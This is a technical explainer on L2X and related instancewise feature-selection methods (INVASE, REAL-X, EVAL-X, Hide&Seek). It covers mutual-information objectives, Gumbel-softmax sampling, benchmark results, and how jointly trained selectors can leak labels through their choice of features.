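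## L2X: training a network to select the influential features

L2X, short for "learning to explain", trains a second network, the selector, to pick out a few features of each input that together reveal the most about the model's output. It needs only the model's outputs, whereas DeepLIFT and integrated gradients score every feature by working through the network's internals. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for any classifier, including one whose weights the user can't see. The selector is called an amortised explainer because it takes time to train but then explains each new input in a single forward pass.

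L2X performs instancewise feature selection, which means choosing a separate set of features for each input. In film reviews, for example, the words that reveal one review's verdict may not occur in the next. Ordinary feature selection chooses one set for a whole dataset, such as the ten blood tests that best predict a disease. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) defines the goal of instancewise selection as finding the smallest set of features that gives the same class probabilities as the full input. L2X instead looks for the most informative set of k features, where the user chooses k in advance.

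### Mutual information

L2X measures how informative a set of features is by its mutual information with the output. The mutual information of two random quantities X and Y is

I(X; Y) = E[ log ( p(X, Y) / (p(X) p(Y)) ) ] = E[ log ( p(Y | X) / p(Y) ) ],

where E is the average over all pairs of values. The second form is easier to interpret. The ratio p(Y | X) / p(Y) is the factor by which knowing X changes the probability of the value that Y actually takes. If X and Y are independent, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. If X settles the result of a fair coin toss, the probability rises from ½ to 1, and the mutual information is log 2, or one bit when the logarithm has base 2.

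In L2X, X is an input drawn from the data, and Y is a class drawn according to the model's predicted probabilities for that input. The method therefore explains the model's outputs and needs no true labels.

Mutual information can detect features that matter only in combination. Chen and colleagues used one dataset that resembles the logical operation XOR. The odds that the label is 1 are exp(X₁X₂), so the label is more likely to be 1 when the two features have the same sign. In a simplified version, each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the signs match, the product is 1 and the label is 1 with probability 0.73. If they differ, the probability is 0.27. Given only that X₁ = 1, the probability is the average of 0.73 and 0.27, which is 0.5, the same as without knowing X₁.

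Each feature alone therefore has zero mutual information with the label, while the pair has

0.73 · log₂(0.73 / 0.5) + 0.27 · log₂(0.27 / 0.5) ≈ 0.16 bits.

A procedure that rated features one by one would discard both. L2X rates whole sets, so it can find the pair.

### The best set for each input

If S is the selected set and X_S the values of the features in it, L2X looks for the selection rule that maximises

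I(X_S; Y), where S depends on X and contains k features.

Theorem 1 in *Learning to Explain* gives the optimal rule. For each input x, the rule picks the set S that minimises

E[ log ( 1 / P(Y | x_S) ) | x ].

P(Y | x_S) is the model's output averaged over all inputs that share the selected values. The outer average uses the model's probabilities for the full input x. The theorem holds because the mutual information equals the average over inputs of E[log P(Y | x_S) | x], plus a constant that doesn't depend on the selection. Maximising this expectation for each input therefore maximises the mutual information. A rule that picked worse sets for some inputs would lower the average, so every optimal rule must agree with this one, apart from ties and cases of probability zero.

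The theorem can also be interpreted in terms of codes. An efficient code assigns a message of length log(1/p) to an outcome of probability p, so likelier outcomes get shorter messages. Suppose a sender reports classes drawn from the model's full output, using a code designed by someone who saw only the selected features. The best set of features makes these messages shortest on average.

Suppose the model calls a review positive with probability 0.9. A set of words that by itself implies 0.9 gives an average message length of 0.47 bits, and a set that implies 0.5 gives 1 bit. A set of very enthusiastic words that implies 0.99 gives 0.68 bits, because the rare negative outcome now has a very long message. L2X is therefore trained to select words that reproduce the model's confidence, rather than simply the most positive words.

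### One predictor for all sets

The exact rule takes too much computation to apply. There are 211,876 ways to choose 4 patches of an image from 49, and about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 words from 400. For each set, computing P(Y | x_S) also requires averaging over every way of filling in the features left out.

L2X replaces this unknown distribution with an estimate Q(Y | x_S). Any estimate gives a lower bound:

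E[log P(Y | x_S)] ≥ E[log Q(Y | x_S)],

with equality only when Q is correct. In coding terms, a code built for the wrong probabilities can't be shorter on average than one built for the right ones. Raising the right-hand side can therefore improve both the selection and the estimate. The bound is only as good as the estimate, however, so if Q handles some sets of features badly, the selector will tend to avoid them even when they are informative.

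Estimating Q separately for every set of features would be infeasible, so a single network, the predictor, estimates it for all of them. Its input is the usual size, with zeros replacing the unselected features. For text, an unselected word's whole embedding is set to zero. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call this kind of stand-in for the original model a surrogate. Unlike the original model, the predictor is trained on inputs made up mostly of zeros. But training it alongside the selector permits information leakage, in which the predictor can infer the answer from the choice of features itself.

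### Sampling that gradients can pass through

During training, the selector gives each feature a weight, and L2X draws features at random so it can try different sets. Features with higher weights are more likely to be drawn. But a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the selected feature the same and occasionally switches it to another, so the draw has no useful derivative for training the selector.

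L2X gets round this with the Gumbel-softmax trick. To draw one feature from probabilities p₁, …, p_d, the trick takes a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature and computes the noise

Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ).

The feature with the largest log pᵢ + Gᵢ is then an exact random draw from the given probabilities. The randomness now comes from outside the selector, and the only step without a useful derivative is picking the largest value. A softmax replaces that step:

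Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to selecting a single feature. Take three features with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and random numbers 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The noisy values are −0.61, 0.30 and −1.79, so the second feature has the largest. At τ = 1, C is about (0.27, 0.65, 0.08), a blend of all three. At τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the second entry is above 0.999. Low temperatures approximate real selection more closely, but they leave the derivatives close to zero for most draws.

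To select k features, L2X makes k independent draws C¹, …, Cᵏ and takes the largest value for each feature:

Vᵢ = maxⱼ Cᵢʲ.

With k = 2, draws of (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) and (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) give V = (0.95, 0.97, 0.01). Multiplying each feature by its entry in V leaves the first two nearly unchanged and reduces the third to nearly zero.

### The algorithm

The two networks train together. For each input, the predictor estimates the model's class probabilities from the masked features, and the error is used to update both networks. No gradient passes through the model itself.

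```
TRAINING
Given: model m, unlabelled inputs, set size k, temperature τ
Start with random weights for the selector and the predictor
Repeat:
    Take a batch of inputs x and the model's probabilities m(y | x)
    For each x in the batch:
        w = selector(x)                      # one weight per feature
        For j = 1 to k:
            For each feature i:
                u_i = random number between 0 and 1
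                G_i = -log(-log u_i)
            C^j = softmax((w + G) / τ)
        V_i = largest of C^1_i, ..., C^k_i   # for each feature i
        q = predictor(V × x)                 # multiply feature by feature
        loss = -sum over classes y of m(y | x) · log q(y)
    Adjust both networks to reduce the average loss

EXPLAINING A NEW INPUT x
w = selector(x)
Return the k features with the largest weights
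```

The weights w replace log pᵢ in the formula. They needn't be the logs of probabilities that add up to 1, because adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the softmax. The explanation step uses neither noise nor the predictor, so the same input always gets the same explanation.

### Repeated draws

Because the draws are independent, the same feature can be drawn more than once, leaving fewer than k features in the mask. This happens often, even with an ideal selector that divides its weight equally among the right k features. All k features appear in half of the masks when k = 2, in 9% when k = 4 and in 0.04% when k = 10. With k = 10, the average mask contains about 6.5 different features.

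The final ranking always returns k different features, so the predictor learns mostly from smaller sets than the user will see. Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, give an example in which the selection itself was too small. L2X could select up to ten words from the review "read the book forget the movie", enough to keep all six, but it left some out, and the confidence of the model under study fell from 0.93 to 0.52.

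Their remedy adds noise to each feature's log-weight once and selects the k features with the largest results, so the same feature is never selected twice. A soft version of this top-k choice lets gradients through. On film reviews, the remedy raised a measure of agreement with the model from 90.7% to 91.7% for explanations made of words, and from 82.9% to 83.2% for explanations made of sentences.

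Other samplers made a larger difference on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where the task is to predict a rating for one aspect of a beer from k selected words. *SIMPLE* (Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) draws exactly k different words and gives the predictor only those words, instead of using a soft mask. For the backward pass, it uses the derivatives of each word's exact probability of being in the set. To find these probabilities without listing every set, its algorithm goes through the words one at a time and tracks the probability of having selected each number of words from 0 to k so far.

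The table compares the two samplers with k = 10. The error is the mean squared error multiplied by 100, and precision is the share of selected words that human annotators marked as relevant to the rating.

| Aspect | Error, L2X | Error, SIMPLE | Precision, L2X | Precision, SIMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10.70 | 2.35 | 30% | 67% |
| Aroma | 6.68 | 2.23 | 27% | 47% |
| Palate | 6.70 | 2.68 | 50% | 45% |
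| Taste | 6.92 | 2.11 | 32% | 42% |

L2X had the higher precision only for palate, where its results varied by about 14 percentage points between runs. For aroma, its error also rose from 5.75 with 5 words to 7.71 with 15, even though more words should make the rating easier to predict. Repeated draws could explain this, since they become more common as k grows, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately.

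*Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) also improved on L2X's sampler with the same kind of data. In its best version, choosing one word affected the chance of choosing its neighbours. This version tended to select runs of adjacent words, which are easier to read than scattered ones. These experiments trained networks to predict human ratings and didn't explain an existing model, so they show that L2X's sampler can be improved but not how faithful L2X's explanations are.

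### The synthetic tests

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on artificial data, where they knew which features determined the label. There were four datasets, mostly with ten random features drawn from a normal distribution:

| Dataset | What determines the odds of label 1 | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | exp(X₁X₂) | 2 |
| Orange skin | exp(X₁² + X₂² + X₃² + X₄² − 4) | 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | exp(−100 sin(2X₁) + 2\|X₂\| + X₃ + exp(−X₄)) | 4 |
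| Switch | X₁ lies near 3 or −3 and decides whether the orange-skin rule applies to one group of four features or the additive rule to another | 5 |

"Learning to Explain" compares L2X with DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, LIME, the plain gradient and gradient×input by using each method to explain the outputs of a network with three hidden layers, trained on each dataset. Each method ranked the features of 10,000 inputs, and its score on each input was the median rank of the relevant features. L2X did best on the additive and switch datasets and tied for best with DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP on XOR. On orange skin, every method came close to a perfect ranking, and L2X and LIME gave the most consistent results.

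A method can get a perfect median rank without ranking all the relevant features first. If it ranks four relevant features 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 10th, the median is 2.5, the same as for a perfect ranking. In the switch dataset, a method could rank the switch last and still get a perfect median of 3. L2X also had the advantage of training with k set to the true number of relevant features.

In the additive dataset, the term −100 sin(2X₁) is usually so much larger than the others that X₁ alone decides the label. A network could therefore do well while nearly ignoring the other three features, and a faithful method would then be unlikely to rank them highly. Chen and colleagues assumed from the networks' error rates that the networks had learned all the relevant features.

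A recent rerun on similar data was much less favourable to L2X. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) used 11 features and a milder additive rule, and made three switch datasets by combining the other rules in pairs. They trained on 10,000 examples and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table gives the median share of relevant features that each method found.

| Dataset | L2X | SHAP | LIME |
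|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 30% | 64% | 19% |
| Orange skin | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Nonlinear additive | 43% | 92% | 96% |
| Switch between XOR and orange skin | 44% | 72% | 54% |
| Switch between XOR and additive | 53% | 74% | 50% |
| Switch between orange skin and additive | 53% | 72% | 51% |

Choosing two of the 11 features at random would find 18% of the relevant ones on XOR, so L2X did only somewhat better than chance. The median rank can't explain the conflict with the 2018 result here, because with two relevant features the median is their average rank, which would be worse if L2X missed either one. One extra irrelevant feature is unlikely to explain it either.

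XOR is a hard case for L2X's sampler because, even with an ideal selector, half of the masks contain only one feature of the pair, which is useless by itself. L2X may also have needed more training, as a typical run took about three seconds. Ellinson and colleagues were also testing L2X as a rival to their own method. Still, the rerun shows that L2X doesn't reliably find the relevant features on the kind of data it was first tested on.

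It also checked the switch feature separately, which the median rank doesn't show on its own. L2X identified the switch as important for only about 58% of inputs, though the switch matters for all of them. Ellinson and colleagues attribute this to information leakage.

### Film reviews and handwritten digits

Chen and colleagues introduced post-hoc accuracy for real data, where nobody knows the relevant features. They kept the selected features, set the rest to zero and ran the original model again. Post-hoc accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model still predicts the same class as on the full input. A selection that preserves the model's prediction counts as successful even if that prediction was wrong.

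The first experiment used IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative and averaging 231 words. The model was a convolutional network that classified about 90% of the test reviews correctly. L2X selected ten words from each review. Its selector combined information from neighbouring words with information from the whole review, so the same word could receive a high weight in one review and a low one in another. Given only the ten selected words, the model assigned the same label as it had for the full review in 90.8% of cases.

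Chen and colleagues also showed the ten words to people recruited online and asked whether the review was positive or negative. Across 500 reviews, the answers matched the model's prediction 84.4% of the time. They compared this with the 83.3% reported in earlier work for people who read the full reviews. The comparison somewhat favors L2X because the 84.4% excludes reviews whose ten words seemed neutral. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, human agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

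In the second experiment, L2X explained a model that uses one LSTM to read each sentence separately and another to combine them. Reviews averaged 10.7 sentences, and L2X selected one from each. The model gave the same answer from that sentence alone as from the whole review for 84.9% of reviews according to the results table, or 84.4% according to the text. Human readers matched the model 77.4% of the time.

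The third used MNIST images of the digits 3 and 8, and a network that told them apart with 99.7% accuracy. L2X divided each image into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and selected four of them, about 8% of the image. The network's answer stayed the same for 95.8% of images.

| Data | Selected | Model keeps its answer | People match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 10 words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
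| Film reviews, sentences | 1 sentence | 84.9% or 84.4% | 77.4% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | Not tested |

These percentages are hard to judge because Chen and colleagues did not report results on the same data for any other method or for randomly selected features. With two classes of similar size, guessing would already give about 50%. A high score shows that the selected features are enough to reproduce the model's answer, but other sets may do so equally well, including the features the model mainly relied on.

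Setting unselected patches to zero also causes a problem with the digits, because zero means black and most of a digit image is black already. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in the empty space on its left side, but the predictor receives the same values for an empty patch whether or not L2X selects it. Revealing its values therefore cannot improve the prediction. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients have the same problem with a black reference. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, found that replacing missing features with several plausible values, drawn at random, gave more reasonable selections than using a fixed value.

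### What L2X gives up

The selector's weights rank the features but don't measure their contributions. The weights have no meaningful sign, so a selected word may have pushed the model toward its answer or away from it. For the example neuron, DeepLIFT gave the two inputs scores of 6 and −1. L2X would at best return the first input with k = 1, and would return both with k = 2, without indicating that the second lowered the output.

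Completeness doesn't apply either, because L2X has no reference output and no difference to divide up. Users therefore lose the simple check that catches many programming errors in DeepLIFT. Chen and colleagues see the lack of additive scores as an advantage, since a set of features can be informative in ways that a sum of separate contributions can't capture, as with XOR. The drawback is that the explanation doesn't show whether the features in the set work together or separately.

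The third loss comes from selecting the same number of features, k, for every input. A reviewer may state a verdict in a single word or take a whole paragraph. In two of the switch datasets from the 2026 rerun, five features matter for half of the inputs and three for the other half. With k = 5, any method must return at least two irrelevant features when only three matter, while a smaller k would miss relevant features when five matter. *INVASE* (Yoon et al., 2019) addressed this by letting the selector choose different numbers of features for different inputs.

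L2X's objective also differs from what most attribution methods measure. In the earlier example of a table that lists one measurement as both u and v, integrated gradients give v a score of zero if the network uses only u. But v carries as much information about the output as u does, so L2X with k = 1 could select either. With k = 2, selecting both gains nothing, even if the network uses both, because the second adds no information. An L2X selection can therefore include features that the network ignores and leave out features that it uses.

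## How a trained selector can leak the answer, and how this is prevented

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on all ten MNIST digits and had it select one pixel per image (k = 1). Its predictor classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, although the value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. The selector, which receives the whole image, had learned to identify the digit and encode it in the position of the selected pixel, and the predictor had learned which position meant which digit.

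This is called information leakage. The highlighted pixel lets the predictor answer correctly but doesn't show a user what distinguishes a 7 from other digits. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for text, in which a selector highlights a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

The leak comes from a gap between L2X's theory and its training. The theory rates a set S by P(Y | x_S), which uses only the selected values. But the trained predictor also receives the pattern of blanks, which the selector chose after seeing the whole input. It can therefore learn

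P(Y | x_S, the selector chose S).

The two probabilities are equal only if the choice of S adds no information about Y beyond what the selected values give. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding the answer when the choice does add such information. A full stop appears in nearly every review, so its presence gives almost no information about the verdict, but the selector's choice of it is enough to identify the verdict.

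### INVASE and the price of each feature

INVASE, which lets the number of selected features vary, can leak the answer in the same way. Its selector gives each feature a probability of being kept, then samples each feature independently. A penalty λ for every selected feature keeps the sets small.

Instead of softening its random draws as L2X does, INVASE uses actor-critic training, a technique from reinforcement learning. The selector (the actor) draws a set S, and the predictor (the critic) estimates the class from it. A third network makes the same prediction from the full input, as a baseline. The reward for the set is

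r = log q_pred(y | x_S) − log q_base(y | x) − λ|S|,

where y is the correct class. Training makes sets with high rewards more likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change which set is best for an input, but it makes the updates less noisy because some inputs are harder than others.

The penalty on each selected feature encourages the selector to leak the answer. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the baseline gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. If the predictor reaches 0.8 using three relevant features, the reward is log(0.8/0.9) − 0.3 ≈ −0.42. If it reaches 0.8 using one feature that serves as a code for the class, the reward is about −0.22.

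### One feature can be enough

Jethani and colleagues proved two lemmas about selectors trained jointly with their predictors under such a penalty. The first applies to classification where the input fully determines the class. If there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

The proof counts the messages that a selection can carry. With 784 pixels, there are 784 ways to select one and one way to select none, so there are 785 possible messages, enough to give each of the ten digits its own. The proof extends to uncertain labels by letting each message stand for a list of class probabilities instead of a single class. Selections of up to two pixels provide 307,721 messages, enough to convey the selector's confidence fairly precisely.

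L2X has no penalty, but a user who looks for the smallest k that keeps accuracy high creates the same incentive. In the MNIST experiment, Jethani and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 200 and chose 1, the smallest value whose accuracy was within 5% of that of a network given the whole image.

### Features that only choose a branch

The second lemma concerns features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. Cardiac imaging is informative when the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal. When the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pick the imaging result for the first group and the X-ray for the second, and the predictor can infer whether troponin is abnormal from which one it receives. The selector can therefore leave out troponin, even though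 it matters for every patient, because selecting it would add to the penalty without improving the prediction.

According to the lemma, the best solution omits such control-flow features whenever each branch uses a different set of features. Ellinson and colleagues proved a related result without this condition. They consider switch features, whose effect depends only on which range the value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on one group of drinks below 20 °C and on another above it. The selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank temperature means warm.

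A selector and predictor trained together can therefore omit a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range, without losing accuracy. If the feature has two equally likely ranges, that is at least half of all inputs. The result shows that such a solution exists and scores better on the training objective than one that does not leak the answer, but it does not show that training will find it.

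In the 2026 rerun on synthetic switch datasets, INVASE selected the switch for about 51% of inputs and L2X for 58%. Ellinson and colleagues take these rates as support for their bound of one half. But training can push the rate well below that, because the branches in these datasets use different features, and the second lemma then allows the switch never to be selected. When they made the features slightly correlated, INVASE selected the switch for only 6% of inputs, averaged over one run on each dataset.

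### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues prevent the leak by training the predictor on random masks. They keep or blank each feature with probability ½, regardless of the input, so the pattern of blanks carries no information about the class. A predictor trained to the optimum this way gives the true P(Y | x_S) for every set S.

This predictor has two uses. The first is EVAL-X, an independent evaluator that predicts the label from the features another method selected. If that method's own predictor can predict the label from those features but EVAL-X can't, the method's predictor was probably relying on a code. Retraining a network on the selected features wouldn't expose this, because the new network could learn the code too.

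REAL-X is a selector trained against such a predictor. For each training input, it uses a random mask to update only the predictor and a mask drawn by the selector to update only the selector. As in INVASE, the selector is penalized for each feature it selects. The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it can't learn to infer the label from the selector's choice of features. Because the masks are discrete, REAL-X estimates the selector's gradient with REBAR, which uses a continuous approximation of each draw to reduce noise in the estimate.

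EVAL-X has to make predictions from every possible set of features, which is difficult for a single network. To check how well it does this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets of 11 features. EVAL-X gave the methods slightly lower scores than these networks did, by at most 0.027 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranked them almost identically.

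### What the independent evaluator found

The first test used the three switch datasets. It included BASE-X, a control that uses similar optimisation and a similar penalty to REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together. The table gives the range over the three datasets.

| Method | Switch selected | Relevant features found | Selected features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 94–98% | 3–11% |
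| L2X | 24–62% | 79–81% | 19–22% |
| INVASE | 38–47% | 80–86% | 1–3% |
| BASE-X | 25–35% | 76–85% | 1–2% |

BASE-X's failure shows that REAL-X succeeds because of separate training, not a better optimiser. REAL-X does select more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the dataset that switches between XOR and orange skin, INVASE also looked better by its own predictor's accuracy, at 71.3% against 70.1% for REAL-X. But when evaluated with EVAL-X, REAL-X was more accurate, at 68.6% against 66.8% for INVASE.

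On MNIST the differences were much larger:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |

Guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so without the code, L2X's pixel gave almost no information about the digit. BASE-X marked some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting very few pixels or none. INVASE instead selected much the same pixels for every digit, which looks more like poor optimisation than a code.

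The third test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. A network that saw the full images classified 78.0% correctly. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor but only 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. INVASE scored 52.3% with EVAL-X. All three EVAL-X scores are close to what guessing would achieve, and REAL-X did better.

EVAL-X has the same design as the predictor that REAL-X trains against, which gives REAL-X an advantage in these comparisons. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the four selections for 50 of the X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis, with ties allowed. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. Radiologists can judge only whether a selection is plausible, but their ranking doesn't depend on EVAL-X and also puts REAL-X first.

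### Selections that pass the evaluator

EVAL-X detects arbitrary codes, such as a pixel position that stands for a digit. Hsia and colleagues showed that it misses codes made of words that already suggest the label. For a film-review classifier with 92.5% accuracy, they built explanations from only its predicted label. They calculated the ratio of each word's frequency in training reviews with that label to its frequency in the other training reviews, then selected the words in the review with the highest ratios.

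EVAL-X predicted the correct label 83.7% of the time from ten words per review and 92.4% of the time from 100 words. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so these explanations went undetected. With direct access to the evaluator, they could use an even simpler trick and search each review for a single word that makes EVAL-X output the desired label.

A word like "superb" is real evidence of a positive review, but the choice to show it can reveal more than the word does. If a review contains both "superb" and "tedious" and the classifier calls it positive, the procedure shows "superb" and hides "tedious". Someone who knows how the procedure works can then infer the verdict with more confidence than the word itself justifies. This is leakage as Puli and colleagues define it, because the selection adds information beyond the selected values.

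Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X doesn't reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it. Two scores based on retraining, ROAR and FRESH, don't either, but the group's own score, STRIPE-X, does. They used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models gave for the sentiment of film reviews. So any explainer, not just a selector trained with a predictor, can cause the problem if it predicts the answer from the whole input and then uses that prediction to choose what to show.

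### Replacing zeros with plausible values

REAL-X has a different weakness. Its predictor trains on random masks, which look very different from the masks its selector produces. A random mask over 784 pixels keeps about 392 of them, give or take a few dozen, so the predictor almost never trains on a selection of 40. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why REAL-X predicts less accurately when it selects few features.

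The value used for missing features also matters. Jethani and colleagues recommend one that never occurs in the data, so the predictor can tell a missing feature from a real zero, although their experiments used zero. Senetaire and colleagues tried constants from −10 to 9 on one of the switch datasets. Selections were best with constants between −1 and 1, well inside the range of the data, and much worse outside that range. This held for both joint training and a predictor trained on random masks.

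Senetaire and colleagues prefer to replace unselected features with random draws from a model of the data rather than with a constant. The replaced features then no longer stand out, which makes it harder for the selector to encode the answer in them. They tested this on images that place a handwritten digit next to a picture of clothing, in random order, with the digit as the label. The clothing is irrelevant, so any pixel selected there is a mistake and suggests that the predictor is using the pattern of selected pixels rather than their content. When the methods selected about 10% of the pixels, random draws led to fewer such mistakes than the zeros used by L2X and INVASE or the approach used by REAL-X. However, the test can't detect a code that uses only pixels on the digit's side.

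### Hide&Seek

Hide&Seek, which Ellinson and colleagues presented in 2026, also uses random draws, and it needs neither discrete selections nor a separately trained predictor. Its first network, Hide, gives each feature a mask value mⱼ between 0 and 1. The method then mixes the feature with a random value x̂ⱼ:

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ.

The random value comes from the same column of the training data. If a customer is 40 and the random value is 60, a mask value of 0.9 gives 42 and a mask value of 0.1 gives 58. The second network, Seek, predicts the label from these mixtures. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary gradients can train both networks together. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

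The loss at training round t combines the prediction error with a penalty on the average mask value:

loss = −log q(y | z) + λₜ · (1/d) Σⱼ mⱼ,  with λₜ = (t/T)² λ_max.

Here d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds, 500 in the experiments. The penalty starts near zero and reaches only a quarter of its maximum halfway through, so the networks have time to learn which features are useful before the penalty forces them to drop any. Averaged over six synthetic datasets, the method found 98% of the relevant features with this quadratic schedule, but only 78% when the penalty grew linearly and 38% when it grew with the square root of t. Steeper schedules worked about as well as the quadratic one.

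### Accuracy on the synthetic data

The next table extends the earlier comparison of L2X, SHAP and LIME on these six datasets. In each cell, the first number is the true-positive rate, the percentage of relevant features that the method found. The second is the false-discovery rate, the percentage of its selected features that were irrelevant.

| Dataset | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X | SHAP | LIME | L2X |
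|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 64 / 36 | 19 / 81 | 30 / 70 |
| Orange skin | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |
| Nonlinear additive | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 92 / 8 | 96 / 4 | 43 / 57 |
| Switch: XOR, orange skin | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 | 44 / 65 |
| Switch: XOR, additive | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 74 / 38 | 50 / 54 | 53 / 57 |
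| Switch: orange skin, additive | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 72 / 28 | 51 / 49 | 53 / 47 |

SHAP, LIME and L2X return a fixed number of features, which inflates their false-discovery rates on the first two switch datasets. However, this explains little of L2X's high rate. When L2X returned three features instead of five, its rate stayed at 65% on one dataset and fell from 57% to 53% on the other.

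Hide&Seek and REAL-X both selected the switch for every input in their median run. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch by hand to INVASE's selections on the switch datasets, its true-positive rate rose to between 99.8% and 99.9%, so leakage accounts for nearly all of its shortfall there.

L2X did poorly partly because it had too little data. With a million training examples instead of 10,000, it found all the relevant features on XOR and orange skin, and 83% to 91% of them on the switch datasets, where Hide&Seek still did better, at 98% to 100%. The larger experiment was run only once per dataset.

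### Where Hide&Seek does worse

Real features are often correlated, so Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test with the records of 30,000 credit card customers. The features included bills and payments from consecutive months, and the customer's age was the switch. The researchers generated the labels with the same six rules, so they still knew which features were relevant.

| Rule applied to the credit data | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
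|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 22 |
| Orange skin | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
| Nonlinear additive | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 63 / 11 |
| Switch: XOR, orange skin | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Switch: XOR, additive | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| Switch: orange skin, additive | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

On orange skin, INVASE's selection was perfect, while Hide&Seek missed a third of the relevant features. Ellinson and colleagues don't explain why, but the rule for this dataset seems to depend on several consecutive monthly bills, so one month's bill could partly substitute for another's. Hide&Seek still predicted the labels better than INVASE on this dataset, so good predictions don't guarantee a good selection. On all three switch datasets, about a third of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

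Hide&Seek also lost some of its lead when 89 noise features were added, for a total of 100. The F1 score combines the two rates into one number, and the best score is 100. On the dataset that switches between orange skin and the additive rule, Hide&Seek scored 70 and INVASE 84. On XOR, Hide&Seek scored 90, while INVASE scored 0 or 100 depending on the penalty, and the usual way of tuning led to the setting that scored 0. So Hide&Seek is easier to tune but isn't always more accurate.

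### What the guarantee covers

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible in an idealised version of Hide&Seek, where mask values are exactly 0 or 1 and replacements come from the conditional distribution of the missing features given the selected ones. The completed input would then follow the same distribution as real data, so the predictor couldn't detect which values were replacements.

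The tested method differs from this in two ways. First, it draws each replacement from the feature's overall (marginal) distribution, ignoring the other features. This can put a very large bill between two very small ones, and a predictor could learn to recognise such combinations as artificial. Second, its masks are continuous. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as unselected, but the mixture that reaches the predictor still has a correlation of about 0.55 with the true value.

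Even the idealised argument has a gap, because it treats the selected set as fixed when the selector actually chooses it after seeing the input. For example, a selector might keep a single feature, equally likely to be positive or negative, only when it is positive. Each negative value is replaced with a random draw, which is negative half the time. The predictor then receives a negative value for a quarter of the inputs, and each of these reveals that the original was negative, even though the selector didn't select it. Random draws make this leak much weaker than a fixed zero would, but they don't remove it.

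In the experiments, the remaining leak made little difference. Hide&Seek selected the switch for more than 99% of inputs even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. Ellinson and colleagues also tried knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations and so come closer to conditional draws. Knockoffs did no better, and on one switch dataset the true-positive rate fell from 98% to 89%.

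### Masks for photographs

Photographs raise a further problem, since neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) describes an experiment that hid 60% of the pixels in photographs of ten kinds of object, using an evenly spaced pattern that ignored the content. A classifier trained on these images reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 89.4% on the full images. A selection of pixels can therefore preserve a prediction without explaining it, even when the selection doesn't encode the answer.

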